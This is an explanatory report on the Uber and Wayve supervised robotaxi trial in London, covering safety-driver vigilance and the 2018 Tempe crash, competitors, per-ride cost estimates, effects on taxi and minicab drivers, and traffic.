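People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people to monitor a machine for rare failures, which they do poorly, while taking away the practice they need to step in well.

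IIHS makes a similar point about driver assistance systems in ordinary cars. Supervising these systems is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and many drivers trust them too much. Professional safety drivers are trained, and their employer can monitor them, so they should do better than a tired commuter. But an uneventful shift is still monotonous for a trained driver, and at 20 mph a car travels about 18 metres during a two-second glance at a phone.

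### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's own test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and the only person inside was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

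- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's path.
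- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and was relying on the safety driver to act if the danger was real.
- **0.2 seconds:** The car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- **Impact:** The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel just before the collision and braked just after it.

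Vasquez had been looking down for most of those seconds. Investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show. They concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one some months earlier. Managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera that pointed at the driver. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

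The crash shows why it is risky to treat a human as the backup for every software fault. Uber's engineers let the software wait because a person was supposed to be watching, but the company had done little to make sure that she was. Both protections failed in the same few seconds. The earlier calculation, with a driver who catches 95% of mistakes, assumes that the driver is equally alert every time. But a driver can be inattentive for a whole shift, which can remove several protections at once.

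Wayve's software works differently from Uber's and is eight years newer, and its cars often drive more slowly, so the same thing will not necessarily happen in London. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Britain's Code of Practice suggests similar precautions but is not binding, and the London cars carry one safety driver each. Neither company appears to have published how long the safety drivers' shifts are, how it checks that they are watching the road, or whether the Mustang's own emergency braking stays on while Wayve's software is driving.

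## Who is competing to run robotaxis in London and Europe, and can they make money?

Waymo and the Chinese technology company Baidu are the main rivals to Uber and Wayve in London. Neither appeared to be carrying paying passengers there by early December 2026. Robotaxis in London probably lose money on every ride for now, because each car needs a paid driver as well as expensive equipment. By a rough calculation, a supervised robotaxi ride costs about £19, compared with £13 for an ordinary Uber ride and £11 for a driverless one.

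### Uber's plan

Uber abandoned its own self-driving project after the 2018 crash in Arizona and a trade secrets lawsuit, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*. Waymo, which filed the lawsuit, now supplies some of the robotaxis on Uber's app.

Uber (2025) told investors that it wanted to combine human drivers and autonomous vehicles in "a single marketplace". The main attraction is that Uber could meet changing demand without leaving robotaxis idle. Suppose an area needs 100 cars on a Tuesday afternoon and 300 on a Saturday night. A company with only robotaxis must either buy 300 and leave most parked on Tuesday, or turn people away on Saturday. Uber could keep 100 robotaxis busy all week and rely on human drivers for the rest.

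Uber had autonomous services in seven cities by August 2026 and planned eight more by the end of the year, according to ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026). In November it forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its app by year-end and more than 2,000 by 2027, as ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reports. Waymo probably owns some of the 700, since Uber users can book its cars in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

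The plan's weakness is that a supplier with good enough cars may not need Uber. Martin Szumski, who covers Uber for the research firm Morningstar, thinks it would do best by letting partners own the vehicles. But Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities alone, which makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself (Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*).

In July 2025, Uber agreed to buy and operate at least 20,000 electric SUVs over six years, TTNews reported. The American carmaker Lucid would build them, and Nuro, a self-driving technology company, would supply the software. Uber has since raised its order to at least 35,000 vehicles and its total investment in Lucid to $500 million, according to AZ Big Media's *Lucid significantly expands its partnership with Uber*.

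Uber also has a deal with the electric carmaker Rivian for 10,000 SUVs, which could grow to 40,000 if the cars' self-driving technology meets certain targets. S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026) adds that Uber has set aside more than $100 million for charging hubs.

These orders total at least 45,000 vehicles, more than 20 times the number Uber expects to have on its app by 2027. Much could change before most of them arrive, and the first Lucids are already late. The companies originally planned to launch in an American city in 2026. They began testing with nobody at the wheel around Palo Alto and Mountain View, California, on 24 November and now plan to open to paying riders in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*.

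### Who does what in London, and who pays for Wayve

Ford built the cars in the London trial, Wayve added the sensors and software, and Uber finds the customers. The Next Web reports that Uber also runs the fleet, which would make it responsible for upkeep. newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* calls the people at the wheel "Wayve's safety drivers", so Wayve may be supplying the most expensive part of the service. The companies have not published how they split the fare or the costs.

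Wayve can afford to lose money on 15 cars. It raised $1.2 billion in its February 2026 funding round, at a valuation of $8.6 billion. Uber promised up to $300 million more if Wayve's robotaxi launches met agreed milestones. At that valuation, the full $300 million would buy a little over 3% of Wayve. Uber already held shares, and neither company appears to have disclosed the size of Uber's stake.

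Nvidia, Microsoft and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also invested in the round. Wayve has taken money from the chip companies AMD, Arm and Qualcomm too.

The carmakers are Wayve's customers as well as its investors. Nissan and Stellantis plan to put its software into privately owned cars, which could bring in money long before London allows driverless taxis. Wayve therefore doesn't depend on robotaxis alone, and the London service is partly an advertisement for its software. Uber, Wayve and Nissan are also running a supervised pilot in Tokyo.

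### The rivals in London

Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer Londoners rides "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026. Customers would book through Waymo's own app, and a company called Moove would look after the fleet. The first test area covered 259 square kilometres, about a sixth of Greater London, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025).

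In January 2026 Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, gave a more precise launch date of the fourth quarter of that year, according to The Independent's *Waymo reveals date for London driverless taxi launch*. Waymo had about 100 electric Jaguars testing in London from March. In a progress report on 14 April, Waymo (2026) said its software had begun driving them with trained specialists at the wheel. It was also preparing several service centres across the city.

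Waymo therefore has six or seven times as many cars in London as Uber and Wayve, but it was still testing them without passengers in September, according to The Irish Times.

Waymo will almost certainly miss its target for a driverless launch. It does not appear to have announced an application for the APS permit it needs, and if DVSA asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL would have until 16 January to answer. Waymo could meet its target only if it had applied without announcing it and TfL consented quickly.

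Waymo's nationwide suspension of motorway trips in the US may further complicate its launch. Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, asked what the suspension might mean for Britain. It could affect airport trips, which Waymo says Londoners want, because the usual routes from central London to Heathrow and Gatwick use motorways. British regulators would probably want to know why Waymo had taken its cars off similar roads in America.

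Baidu is further behind in London, although it has a large driverless business in China. Uber and its American competitor Lyft both announced in December 2025 that they planned to test Baidu's cars in the city. Lyft's tests began in July 2026 through Freenow, the European taxi app it bought in 2025, and the partners expect to carry passengers by 2027. There has been little news of Uber's tests with Baidu since the announcement. If they go ahead, Uber's app could offer Londoners cars from two competing developers.

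Bolt, another ride-hailing app, says it will offer autonomous vehicles in London too but has given few details.

| | Uber and Wayve | Waymo | Baidu and Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Ford Mustang Mach-E, later a Nissan | Jaguar I-Pace | Baidu's Apollo Go RT6 |
| Driving software | Wayve | Waymo | Baidu |
| App | Uber | Waymo | Freenow |
| Fleet operations | Uber | Moove | Not announced |
| Stage in early December | Paid, supervised rides | Supervised tests | Supervised tests |

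The last row covers the companies' announcements. None of the three appears to have reported a new stage in London between October and early December.

Uber and Wayve were the first to sell robotaxi rides in London, which gives them a head start in publicity and practice. The Next Web calls the launch a way of "banking the milestone" before Waymo or Baidu arrives, and considers the service a generation behind Waymo's American one. That is a fair comparison of the services now on the road, but it doesn't show whose software would drive better in London without a safety driver, because no company has carried paying passengers there without one.

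### Is London one of Europe's first?

The claim is true if it means a service like an ordinary taxi, where passengers pay a fare and choose their destination, but not if it covers any self-driving vehicle that carries the public. Oslo's public transport authority began carrying passengers in small self-driving shuttles in 2019, on fixed routes with a member of staff aboard.

In the Belgian city of Leuven, two shuttles made by the Chinese company WeRide have run between the railway station and the suburb of Heverlee since January 2026. Anyone with a normal bus ticket can board. The shuttles follow a fixed loop, whereas Wayve's software has to handle far more streets because passengers in London choose their destination.

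In Hamburg, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia has tested a service closer to a taxi, in which passengers can book self-driving vans that have safety drivers aboard. But the passengers had registered as testers, and the project is meant to add to public transport rather than compete with taxis.

Zagreb has the strongest claim to have had robotaxis before London. According to newmobility.news, a service launched there in April 2026, and its operator described it as Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. Uber opened its own service in Zagreb in August.

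| | Person at the wheel | Fare | Choice of destination | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Uber and Wayve | Yes | Same as an ordinary Uber | Anywhere in London except airports | Yes, if the app finds a free car |
| Zagreb, Uber | Yes | Yes | Within the service area | Yes |
| Leuven, WeRide | Unclear | Normal bus ticket | No, a fixed loop | Yes |
| Hamburg, Moia | Yes | Test project | Within the test area | Registered testers |

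London is therefore one of the first European cities with a paid robotaxi service open to the public, though not the first. It is also not ahead in removing the driver, the step that would change the business.

European law makes it hard to expand these services quickly. The EU has technical rules for approving robotaxis, but taxi licences, road rules and insurance mostly remain national or local matters. In Belgium, the Flemish government's plan for autonomous transport says the law does not yet allow a commercial service. Eighteen countries signed an agreement in June to develop common permit rules and large cross-border test areas.

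Britain's single national permit scheme and the size of London's ride-hailing market help explain why American and Chinese companies are testing there.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, warns that companies are announcing services faster than Europe is developing the ability to investigate crashes and compare safety records.

### The scale in the United States and China

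Europe's robotaxi services are tiny compared with Waymo's. Waymo had driverless cars in five American cities in October 2025, including 800 in San Francisco, and had reached 14 cities by September 2026. It now completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

In April, Waymo said its cars were covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week. If each of London's 15 cars drives 100 miles a day, together they cover 10,500 miles a week, a distance Waymo's fleet would cover in less than half an hour.

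China's robotaxi services operate on a similar scale to America's. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about half of Waymo's more recent figure. Other Chinese companies also run driverless cars, so China's total is higher.

Running more rides helps a company find rare faults and spread the cost of its engineers. But Alphabet has spent billions of dollars on its subsidiary Waymo over more than a decade, and a large number of rides doesn't show that each one makes money.

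### What one ride costs

None of the companies has published its costs in London. The calculation here uses assumed figures and leaves out tax, the cost of developing the software and any fee Uber pays Wayve to use it:

- **Rides:** Every car completes 18 a day, the average for Waymo's American fleet.
- **Distance:** Each ride covers four miles, plus two empty miles to reach the next passenger. Electricity, tyres and servicing cost 20p a mile.
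- **Drivers:** An ordinary Uber driver works nine hours a day and needs £15 an hour after paying for the car. A safety driver works the same hours and costs an employer £22 an hour.
- **Remote staff:** A driverless car is on the road for 18 hours a day. One remote worker, who also costs £22 an hour, looks after ten cars.
- **Cars:** Payments and insurance come to £45 a day for an ordinary car and £72 for a robotaxi.
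- **Depot:** Cleaning, charging and parking cost £18 a day for a supervised car. They cost £36 for a driverless one, because nobody aboard can wipe a seat or shut a door. Ordinary drivers do these jobs in their own time.
- **App:** Payments and customer support cost £2 a ride.

| Cost per ride | Ordinary Uber | Supervised robotaxi | Driverless robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or remote staff | £7.50 | £11.00 | £2.20 |
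| Car and insurance | £2.50 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Cleaning and depot | £0.00 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| Electricity, tyres and servicing | £1.20 | £1.20 | £1.20 |
| App, payments and support | £2.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| **Total** | **£13.20** | **£19.20** | **£11.40** |

On a £15 fare, the ordinary Uber makes £1.80 after costs, the driverless car makes £3.60, and the supervised car loses £4.20.

The Next Web estimates that a supervised car costs roughly the same to run as a normal minicab. The gap in the table comes from assuming that a trained employee costs more than a self-employed driver, and that a car with sensors and computers costs more than one without them. If the safety driver cost only £15 an hour, the supervised ride would cost £15.70, still more than the fare.

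Fifteen cars doing 18 rides a day would lose about £414,000 a year. That is little to Uber, whose free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $2.54 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With 2,000 supervised cars, the loss would be about £55 million a year and would continue until the cars ran without safety drivers.

### Which cost has to fall

The safety driver accounts for £11 of the £19.20 cost of a supervised ride. Even if Uber got the cars and insurance for free, the ride would still cost £15.20. Cheaper cars cannot make the present service profitable at a £15 fare, so the business depends on removing the driver.

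Under these assumptions, a driverless ride becomes cheaper than an ordinary Uber only when each remote worker can look after about six cars. Remote staff cost £22/r per ride, where r is the number of cars per worker. With two cars per worker, that is £11, as much as a safety driver costs. A company that sends a human to help every time a car hesitates at roadworks might never reach six cars per worker.

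The cars also have to stay busy. A driverless car's daily costs, including its share of remote staff, are £147.60 however many passengers it carries. If n is the number of rides a day, the cost per ride in pounds is:

147.60/n + 3.20

A driverless car costs £11.40 per ride at 18 rides a day, £8.12 at 30, and £17.96 at ten, which is more than the fare. It needs about 15 rides a day to cost less per ride than an ordinary Uber.

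The best argument for Uber's strategy is that the company already has millions of customers, so it can keep a robotaxi busy from the first day and send human drivers when there aren't enough robotaxis. Waymo has to attract customers to its own app in each new city, but it has done so in America, and its nearly 4,000 cars average 18 rides a day each.

Wayve's cheap sensors help less than the difference in price suggests. Autocar reported that Wayve's sensors cost up to $2,000 and that converting one of Waymo's Jaguars costs at least $30,000. A car that does 18 rides a day for five years completes 32,850 rides, so $30,000 comes to 91 cents a ride and $2,000 to 6 cents. Saving 85 cents a ride would be worth a lot to a company with half a million rides a week, but Waymo will save far more than that if it removes its safety drivers first.

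### Who would keep the savings

The £3.60 left over from a driverless ride would have to cover Wayve's software, Uber's overheads and both companies' profit. Uber is used to thin margins. Its third-quarter operating profit, by its own adjusted measure, was a record 3.9% of what customers paid for rides and deliveries, equivalent to about 59p on a £15 fare.

Wayve has much more to earn back. Its February round alone was worth about £900 million, at $1.33 to the pound. If Wayve received the entire £3.60, it would need 250 million rides to earn that, which would take nearly ten years at Waymo's present rate. Wayve will also have income from carmakers, so robotaxis don't have to repay the whole amount. But repaying even half would be hard if Uber kept most of the £3.60 or competition pushed fares down.

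Waymo would not have to share its revenue with a separate app or software company in London, though it would have to pay Moove. Uber's bargaining position depends on several developers wanting access to its customers. If Wayve, Baidu and Nuro all produce good driverless cars, Uber can make them compete to offer it better terms. If only Waymo does, Uber will have to accept Waymo's terms or compete against it with human drivers.

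Szumski also suggests that Uber may have to adopt robotaxis sooner than it would like in countries where high fuel prices have contributed to a shortage of ride-hailing drivers. Uber would then be buying cars before it knew whether it could keep them busy, and it would owe payments on each car every day.

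## What could robotaxis mean for London's taxi and minicab drivers?

The Uber and Wayve trial is too small to noticeably reduce the work available to London's drivers. It has at most 15 cars, each with a licensed driver at the wheel, in a city with more than 111,000 licensed private hire drivers. A driverless fleet of several thousand cars would probably cut drivers' pay before it put many of them out of work. The size of the cut would depend on how many of the fleet's rides replaced rides with a human driver.

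### How many drivers there are

| Group | Licensed drivers, 2026 | Drivers for each of 15 Wayve cars |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's London app | About 45,000 | 3,000 |
| Private hire, London | 111,263 | 7,418 |
| Black cabs, London | 15,842 | 1,056 |
| Taxis and private hire, England | 417,300 | 27,820 |

The Uber figure comes from Kersley. The two London totals are TfL's for July, reported in TaxiPoint's *HUGE RISE* (2026) and *Is London’s taxi driver decline in numbers finally beginning to slow?* (2026). The total for England is for 1 April and comes from the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026). It counts licences, so a driver with licences from two councils counts twice. None of the figures accounts for hours worked, so someone who drives only on Saturday nights counts the same as someone who drives 60 hours a week.

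London's private hire trade is growing quickly. The number of licensed drivers rose from 105,032 at the end of March to more than 110,000, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026), which also reports that drivers are waiting longer between bookings. In the last week of those figures, the number rose by 595, about 40 times the number of vehicles in Wayve's fleet of 15. If drivers' pay falls over the next year, the extra drivers are a much more likely cause than the robotaxis.

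Black cabs are in decline for reasons other than robotaxis. In the week to 19 July, TfL issued one new taxi driver's licence. TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING* (2026) reports that 59% of London's black cab drivers were 56 or older in January, compared with about 20% of private hire drivers. Many black cab drivers could retire before London has a sizeable driverless fleet.

Minicab drivers have more to lose than black cab drivers. Their largest age groups are 41 to 45 and 46 to 50, so many have 20 years of work ahead of them. Most of them get their work through apps, which is also how robotaxi companies take bookings, whereas black cabs can still pick people up in the street.

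### What the drivers' organisations want

The Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black cab drivers, doubts that robotaxis will cope with London. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) quotes its general secretary, Steven McNamara, calling them "a solution looking for a problem". He pointed out that pedestrians in Britain may cross the road wherever they like, and wondered how the cars would deal with so many of them. If he is right, robotaxis pose little threat to black cab drivers.

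Frank O'Beirne, a black cab driver for 14 years, told Chan he had taken two blind passengers to a Chinese restaurant near Leicester Square, which turned out to be in the basement of a casino. He parked and walked them there. A driverless car would have left them on the pavement. But most minicab passengers don't need that help, so being able to give it protects only some of drivers' work.

The GMB, a general union with private hire members, wants a plan for drivers before driverless services begin. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind' by driverless cars*, regional organiser Matthew Wright calls for retraining and redeployment. The London Assembly Transport Committee also recommended that TfL seek a fair transition and funding for it, after private hire drivers told its members they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods".

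The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), which organises app drivers, wants the mayor and TfL to refuse driverless cars altogether. Its 2026 petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, warns that the cars will destroy "100,000s of jobs". It puts the number of drivers in the UK at 300,000, including 100,000 in London. Losing that many jobs would mean replacing most of the country's drivers, which no company has come close to doing anywhere. The union's claim that companies are planning for a future with fewer drivers is better supported, since Uber has ordered at least 45,000 self-driving vehicles.

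Both unions have reason to lobby TfL because it can veto a driverless service. TfL could refuse permission, as the IWGB wants, or use its early talks with a company to press for the kind of plan the GMB wants.

### What the companies say

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Chan that robotaxis would be "another choice alongside the Tube, cycling, walking". Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said, "We're not here to replace anyone", and described the company's cars as an extra option for people who would still take black cabs when it suited them.

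Robotaxis can give passengers another option while reducing drivers' income. If a woman takes a Waymo home on Friday night instead of an Uber, she makes the choice Teicher describes, and an Uber driver loses a fare.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said at a conference in September 2025 that he expected Uber to have more human drivers and couriers for the next five to seven years, because the business was growing so fast. But he thought their replacement would be a real issue in 10 to 15 years, when a private hire driver who is 45 now would be between 54 and 59.

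### Where the £42 billion and 40,000 jobs come from

Ministers argue that the technology will create work. In June 2025 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, said that self-driving vehicles could add £42 billion to the economy and create 38,000 jobs by 2035 (Huseyin, 2025, *AV industry could add £42bn to UK economy by 2035, says Alexander*). The UK government had announced the same figures in January 2021, when it published a study by two consultancies and Connected Places Catapult, a publicly funded innovation centre.

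Connected Places Catapult's *Market forecast for connected and autonomous vehicles* forecasts that the British market for these vehicles and their technology will be worth £41.7 billion in 2035. That is roughly what buyers would spend that year, not the amount added to the economy. If someone buys an imported self-driving car for £40,000 instead of an imported ordinary car for £38,000, the market for self-driving cars grows by £40,000, but most of that money would have been spent anyway, and much of it goes abroad.

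In the study's central forecast for 2035, the vehicles are worth £650 billion worldwide and the self-driving and connected technology £99.5 billion, so most of such a total is the value of the ordinary car. The forecast is very uncertain, with a high estimate for the vehicles more than seven times the low one.

The Department for Transport describes the study as covering new British jobs in producing the vehicles and their technology. The 38,000 figure is therefore not a forecast of the net change in jobs, because it does not subtract any work that minicab drivers lose.

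Not every production job would be new, either. In an earlier edition of the forecast, the Transport Systems Catapult predicted 27,400 jobs building the vehicles in 2035, but said these would replace jobs building ordinary ones. It counted only 6,000 jobs making the technology and 3,900 among suppliers as additional. If the later forecast's 38,000 jobs are all additional in the same sense, it is much more optimistic. Even then, few would suit a 50-year-old driver in east London without retraining, and many could be elsewhere in the country.

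The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic of driverless cars, complains in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) that Alexander never explained how the jobs would come about. According to *Transport Committee* (Open Council Network, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a London Assembly hearing in June, experts there also thought the government's economic figures might be too optimistic and that American technology companies could take most of the gains.

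SMMT, the carmakers' trade body, has promoted a study that forecasts 342,000 additional jobs by 2040, nine times Alexander's number. The study covers the whole economy, so it relies on predictions about how other businesses will use the technology as well as who will build it.

### What has happened to drivers elsewhere

Good evidence on how robotaxis affect drivers is scarce even in cities with hundreds of driverless cars, partly because ride-hailing companies hold the trip and pay records. A useful study would compare drivers' hourly earnings inside a robotaxi service area with those just outside it, before and after the cars arrived, but the available figures are much cruder.

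The research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo took 27% of ride-hailing spending within its San Francisco service area in April 2025, up from nothing in August 2023. Waymo very likely took some of its rivals' customers, since it won a quarter of a mature market in 20 months. But its market share doesn't show how much drivers lost. If all of Waymo's customers had been new to ride-hailing, Uber and Lyft drivers would have kept every ride while their companies' share fell to 73%. Waymo also charged more per ride at the time, so its share of rides was smaller than its share of spending.

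In Wuhan, where Baidu was running hundreds of robotaxis by mid-2024, a taxi company asked the city to restrict them. It said four of its 159 taxis (2.5%) had stopped working since April because drivers' incomes had fallen. This figure comes from a single company that wanted protection from robotaxis. Chinese cities also had too many ride-hailing drivers at the time, which alone could explain the fall in incomes.

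Uber's arrival in American cities offers better evidence of how a new rival affects drivers. *Drivers of disruption?* (2018), by the economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, compared taxi drivers' earnings and employment in cities Uber had entered with those in cities it had not yet reached. Earnings fell by about 10% after Uber arrived, but the number of taxi jobs did not fall.

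London's longer experience is less reassuring. The city had about 25,000 black cab drivers in the mid-2010s and has lost more than a third of them since. The pandemic and an ageing workforce contributed, so the decline can't all be attributed to Uber. But the two results are consistent if competition first lowers pay, and lower pay then discourages new recruits. Robotaxis could be harder on drivers than Uber was, because a taxi driver who lost customers to Uber could start driving for Uber.

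### Extra rides or replaced ones

Suppose 1,000 minicab drivers each complete 18 rides in a nine-hour day. Each ride brings in £10 after the app's share and electricity. The car and its insurance cost £45 a day, which leaves each driver £135, or £15 an hour. These figures match the earlier estimate of what a ride costs.

Now 200 driverless cars arrive and complete 18 rides each, or 3,600 a day. If a is the share of those rides that people would not otherwise have taken in a minicab, the human drivers are left with:

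18,000 − 3,600 × (1 − a)

| Share of robotaxi rides that are extra | Rides per human driver | Driver's daily income | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | £135 | £15 |
| Half | 16.2 | £117 | £13 |
| None | 14.4 | £99 | £11 |

In the worst case, drivers would lose 20% of their rides but 27% of their income, because they would still have to pay for the car. If 200 of them left instead, the other 800 would go back to 18 rides and £135 a day. In practice, some would leave and the rest would earn less.

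A driver might not see this as a pay cut at first, because each ride would pay the same and only the waits between rides would get longer. Since 2021 Uber has guaranteed its British drivers at least the minimum wage, but only from when they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger, so the guarantee wouldn't cover those longer waits.

The trial's effect is far smaller. If 15 cars complete 270 rides a day and every one replaces an ordinary Uber ride, each of Uber's 45,000 drivers would lose one ride about every five and a half months. Chan reports that Waymo has operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco. With that many in London, the average driver would lose 0.4 rides a day, worth £4. Full-time drivers would lose more, since many of the 45,000 probably work part-time.

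Drivers can also lose money even when robotaxis bring in new customers. If cheaper driverless cars push fares down by £1 per ride and drivers bear the whole cut, a driver who does 18 rides a day loses £18 a day, even if they keep all their passengers.

Uber's plan to use human drivers only at peak times would also change their hours. In the earlier example, Uber would need no human drivers on a Tuesday afternoon and 200 on a Saturday night. Those hours might suit a student, but they would make it hard to support a family.

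### The new jobs

Robotaxis also need workers. The table shows roughly how many nine-hour shifts a fleet of 1,000 cars would create each day, based on the earlier cost and staffing assumptions and a cost of £16 an hour to employ each depot worker.

| Job | Shifts a day | How long the work is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1,000 while the cars are supervised, then none | Until the cars may run without one |
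| Remote assistance | 200 | Many years, with fewer staff per car as the software improves |
| Cleaning, charging and repairs | Up to 250 | As long as there are robotaxis, though machines may take over some tasks |

Safety driver is the easiest job for a minicab driver to move into, because the law requires the same licence for both. It is also the least secure, because the robotaxi business makes sense only without safety drivers. If each car runs one nine-hour shift a day, the current trial provides work for about 21 people on a five-day week. Developers will need more safety drivers when they introduce new vehicles or expand to new cities, but those jobs would also be temporary.

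Remote assistants could work far from London. Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote staff are in the Philippines. Depot work has to stay near the cars. It could offer former drivers a regular wage and paid holiday, but they would lose the freedom to choose their own hours, which is why some people drive for Uber.

Once the cars were driverless, 1,000 of them would provide at most 450 shifts a day. If all their rides replaced rides with human drivers, drivers would lose 1,000 shifts a day.

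### Could London soften the blow?

Experts at the June hearing suggested retraining drivers and introducing the cars in phases. The speed of the rollout matters because drivers regularly leave the trade. In the week to 26 July, TfL issued 701 new private hire driver licences but the total rose by only 595, so about 106 drivers left. About 220 left the week before. Two weeks is a small sample, but at those rates between 5,500 and 11,400 drivers would leave each year.

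If robotaxis replaced fewer drivers than leave each year, the trade could shrink without anyone being forced out, provided fewer people joined. At present far more people join than leave, and nobody warns applicants about robotaxis. A new driver who signs a five-year deal for an electric car in 2027 could still be paying for it when driverless fleets arrive. Highways News' *Robotaxis* reports that Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, has asked the mayor to include autonomous vehicles in his AI taskforce's work and wants workers to know how the technology could affect their jobs.

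Open Council Network reports that the idea of robotaxi operators paying into a retraining fund came up at another hearing. A charge of 10p a ride on 1,000 cars would raise about £660,000 a year, enough to retrain 130 drivers at £5,000 each. A £1 charge would pay for about 1,300, but it would take more than a quarter of the estimated £3.60 left from each driverless ride after basic costs. The companies would have less reason to resist if every operator in London had to pay the same charge.

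## What could robotaxis change for passengers and London's streets?

Uber and Wayve's 15 supervised cars will change very little for passengers or London's streets. A driverless fleet of several thousand could make it easier to get home from places with poor public transport. It would probably also add to traffic, because the cars drive empty between customers and some customers would otherwise have walked or caught a bus. Passengers would lose the driver, who can help them to the door and may notice if they are ill or in danger.

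### The London Assembly's investigation

The London Assembly's Transport Committee, which has nine members from five parties, spent the summer of 2026 looking into how robotaxis could change London. In its *Call for evidence* (2026), the committee asked how the cars would affect traffic, public transport, disabled people, passengers' safety and drivers' jobs, and what powers the mayor and TfL should seek.

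Academics and a former TfL director gave evidence on 9 June. Disability and cycling groups, Wayve, Waymo and Freenow followed on 24 June. Newham Citizen reported that hecklers, apparently from the taxi trade, repeatedly interrupted that hearing to shout at the Wayve and Waymo representatives. On 14 July, TfL's witnesses were its strategy director, Christina Calderato, and Danny Price, who oversees regulatory compliance (London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026)).

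In its October report, the committee concluded that it had not heard "sufficient evidence to persuade it" that London should welcome the cars, as Wright reports. That is a demand for better evidence, not a call for a permanent ban. Its recommendations included:

- letting TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes, once the full Automated Vehicles Act takes effect
- making operators share data, and monitoring how far their cars drive empty
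- agreeing clearer procedures with the police and other emergency services
- researching how the technology could solve London's existing transport problems.

The technology industry's trade body, techUK (2026), had instead called in July for London to approve the services and said several of its members were preparing to launch.

TfL promised guidance on when it would consent to a driverless service but did not give the committee a date. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has since lobbied for more powers for TfL and raised the possibility of a cap on robotaxi numbers, without proposing a figure, according to a Guardian story summarised in EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

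### How robotaxis add to traffic

The mayor wants Londoners to make 80% of their trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport by 2041, and to cut traffic by 10% to 15%. TfL put the share at about 63% in 2019. A taxi ride doesn't count towards the 80%, so each passenger who switches from a bus to a robotaxi makes the target harder to reach.

The effect on traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. The ride in the earlier cost estimate covers four miles with a passenger and two miles empty, and we assume an ordinary minicab drives the same empty distance.

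| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Miles driven anyway | Miles added |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a minicab | 6 | 0 |
| Driven their own car | 4 | 2 |
| Taken a bus or the Tube, walked or cycled | 0 | 6 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 6 |

The bus counts as zero because it still runs without that passenger. If half the rides replaced minicabs and a tenth replaced private cars, the average ride would add 2.6 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each doing 18 rides a day, would then add about 17 million miles a year. London's traffic is roughly 20 billion miles a year, so the increase would be less than 0.1%. About 12,000 cars would add 1%.

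The early fleets therefore don't put the citywide traffic target at risk, but they could cause local traffic problems, since most customers want to travel to the same few places at the same times.

American researchers have measured these effects for Uber and Lyft, whose human drivers also drive some miles without passengers. For *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019), Alejandro Henao drove for both companies around Denver, gave 416 rides and surveyed 311 passengers. He had no passenger for about 41% of his miles. Based on this one driver's rides in one city, he and his co-author, Wesley Marshall, estimated that the rides led to about 84% more driving than there would have been without ride-hailing.

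Gregory Erhardt and colleagues studied traffic across San Francisco in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019). Weekday traffic delays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Using a model, they estimated that delays would have risen by 22% without Uber and Lyft.

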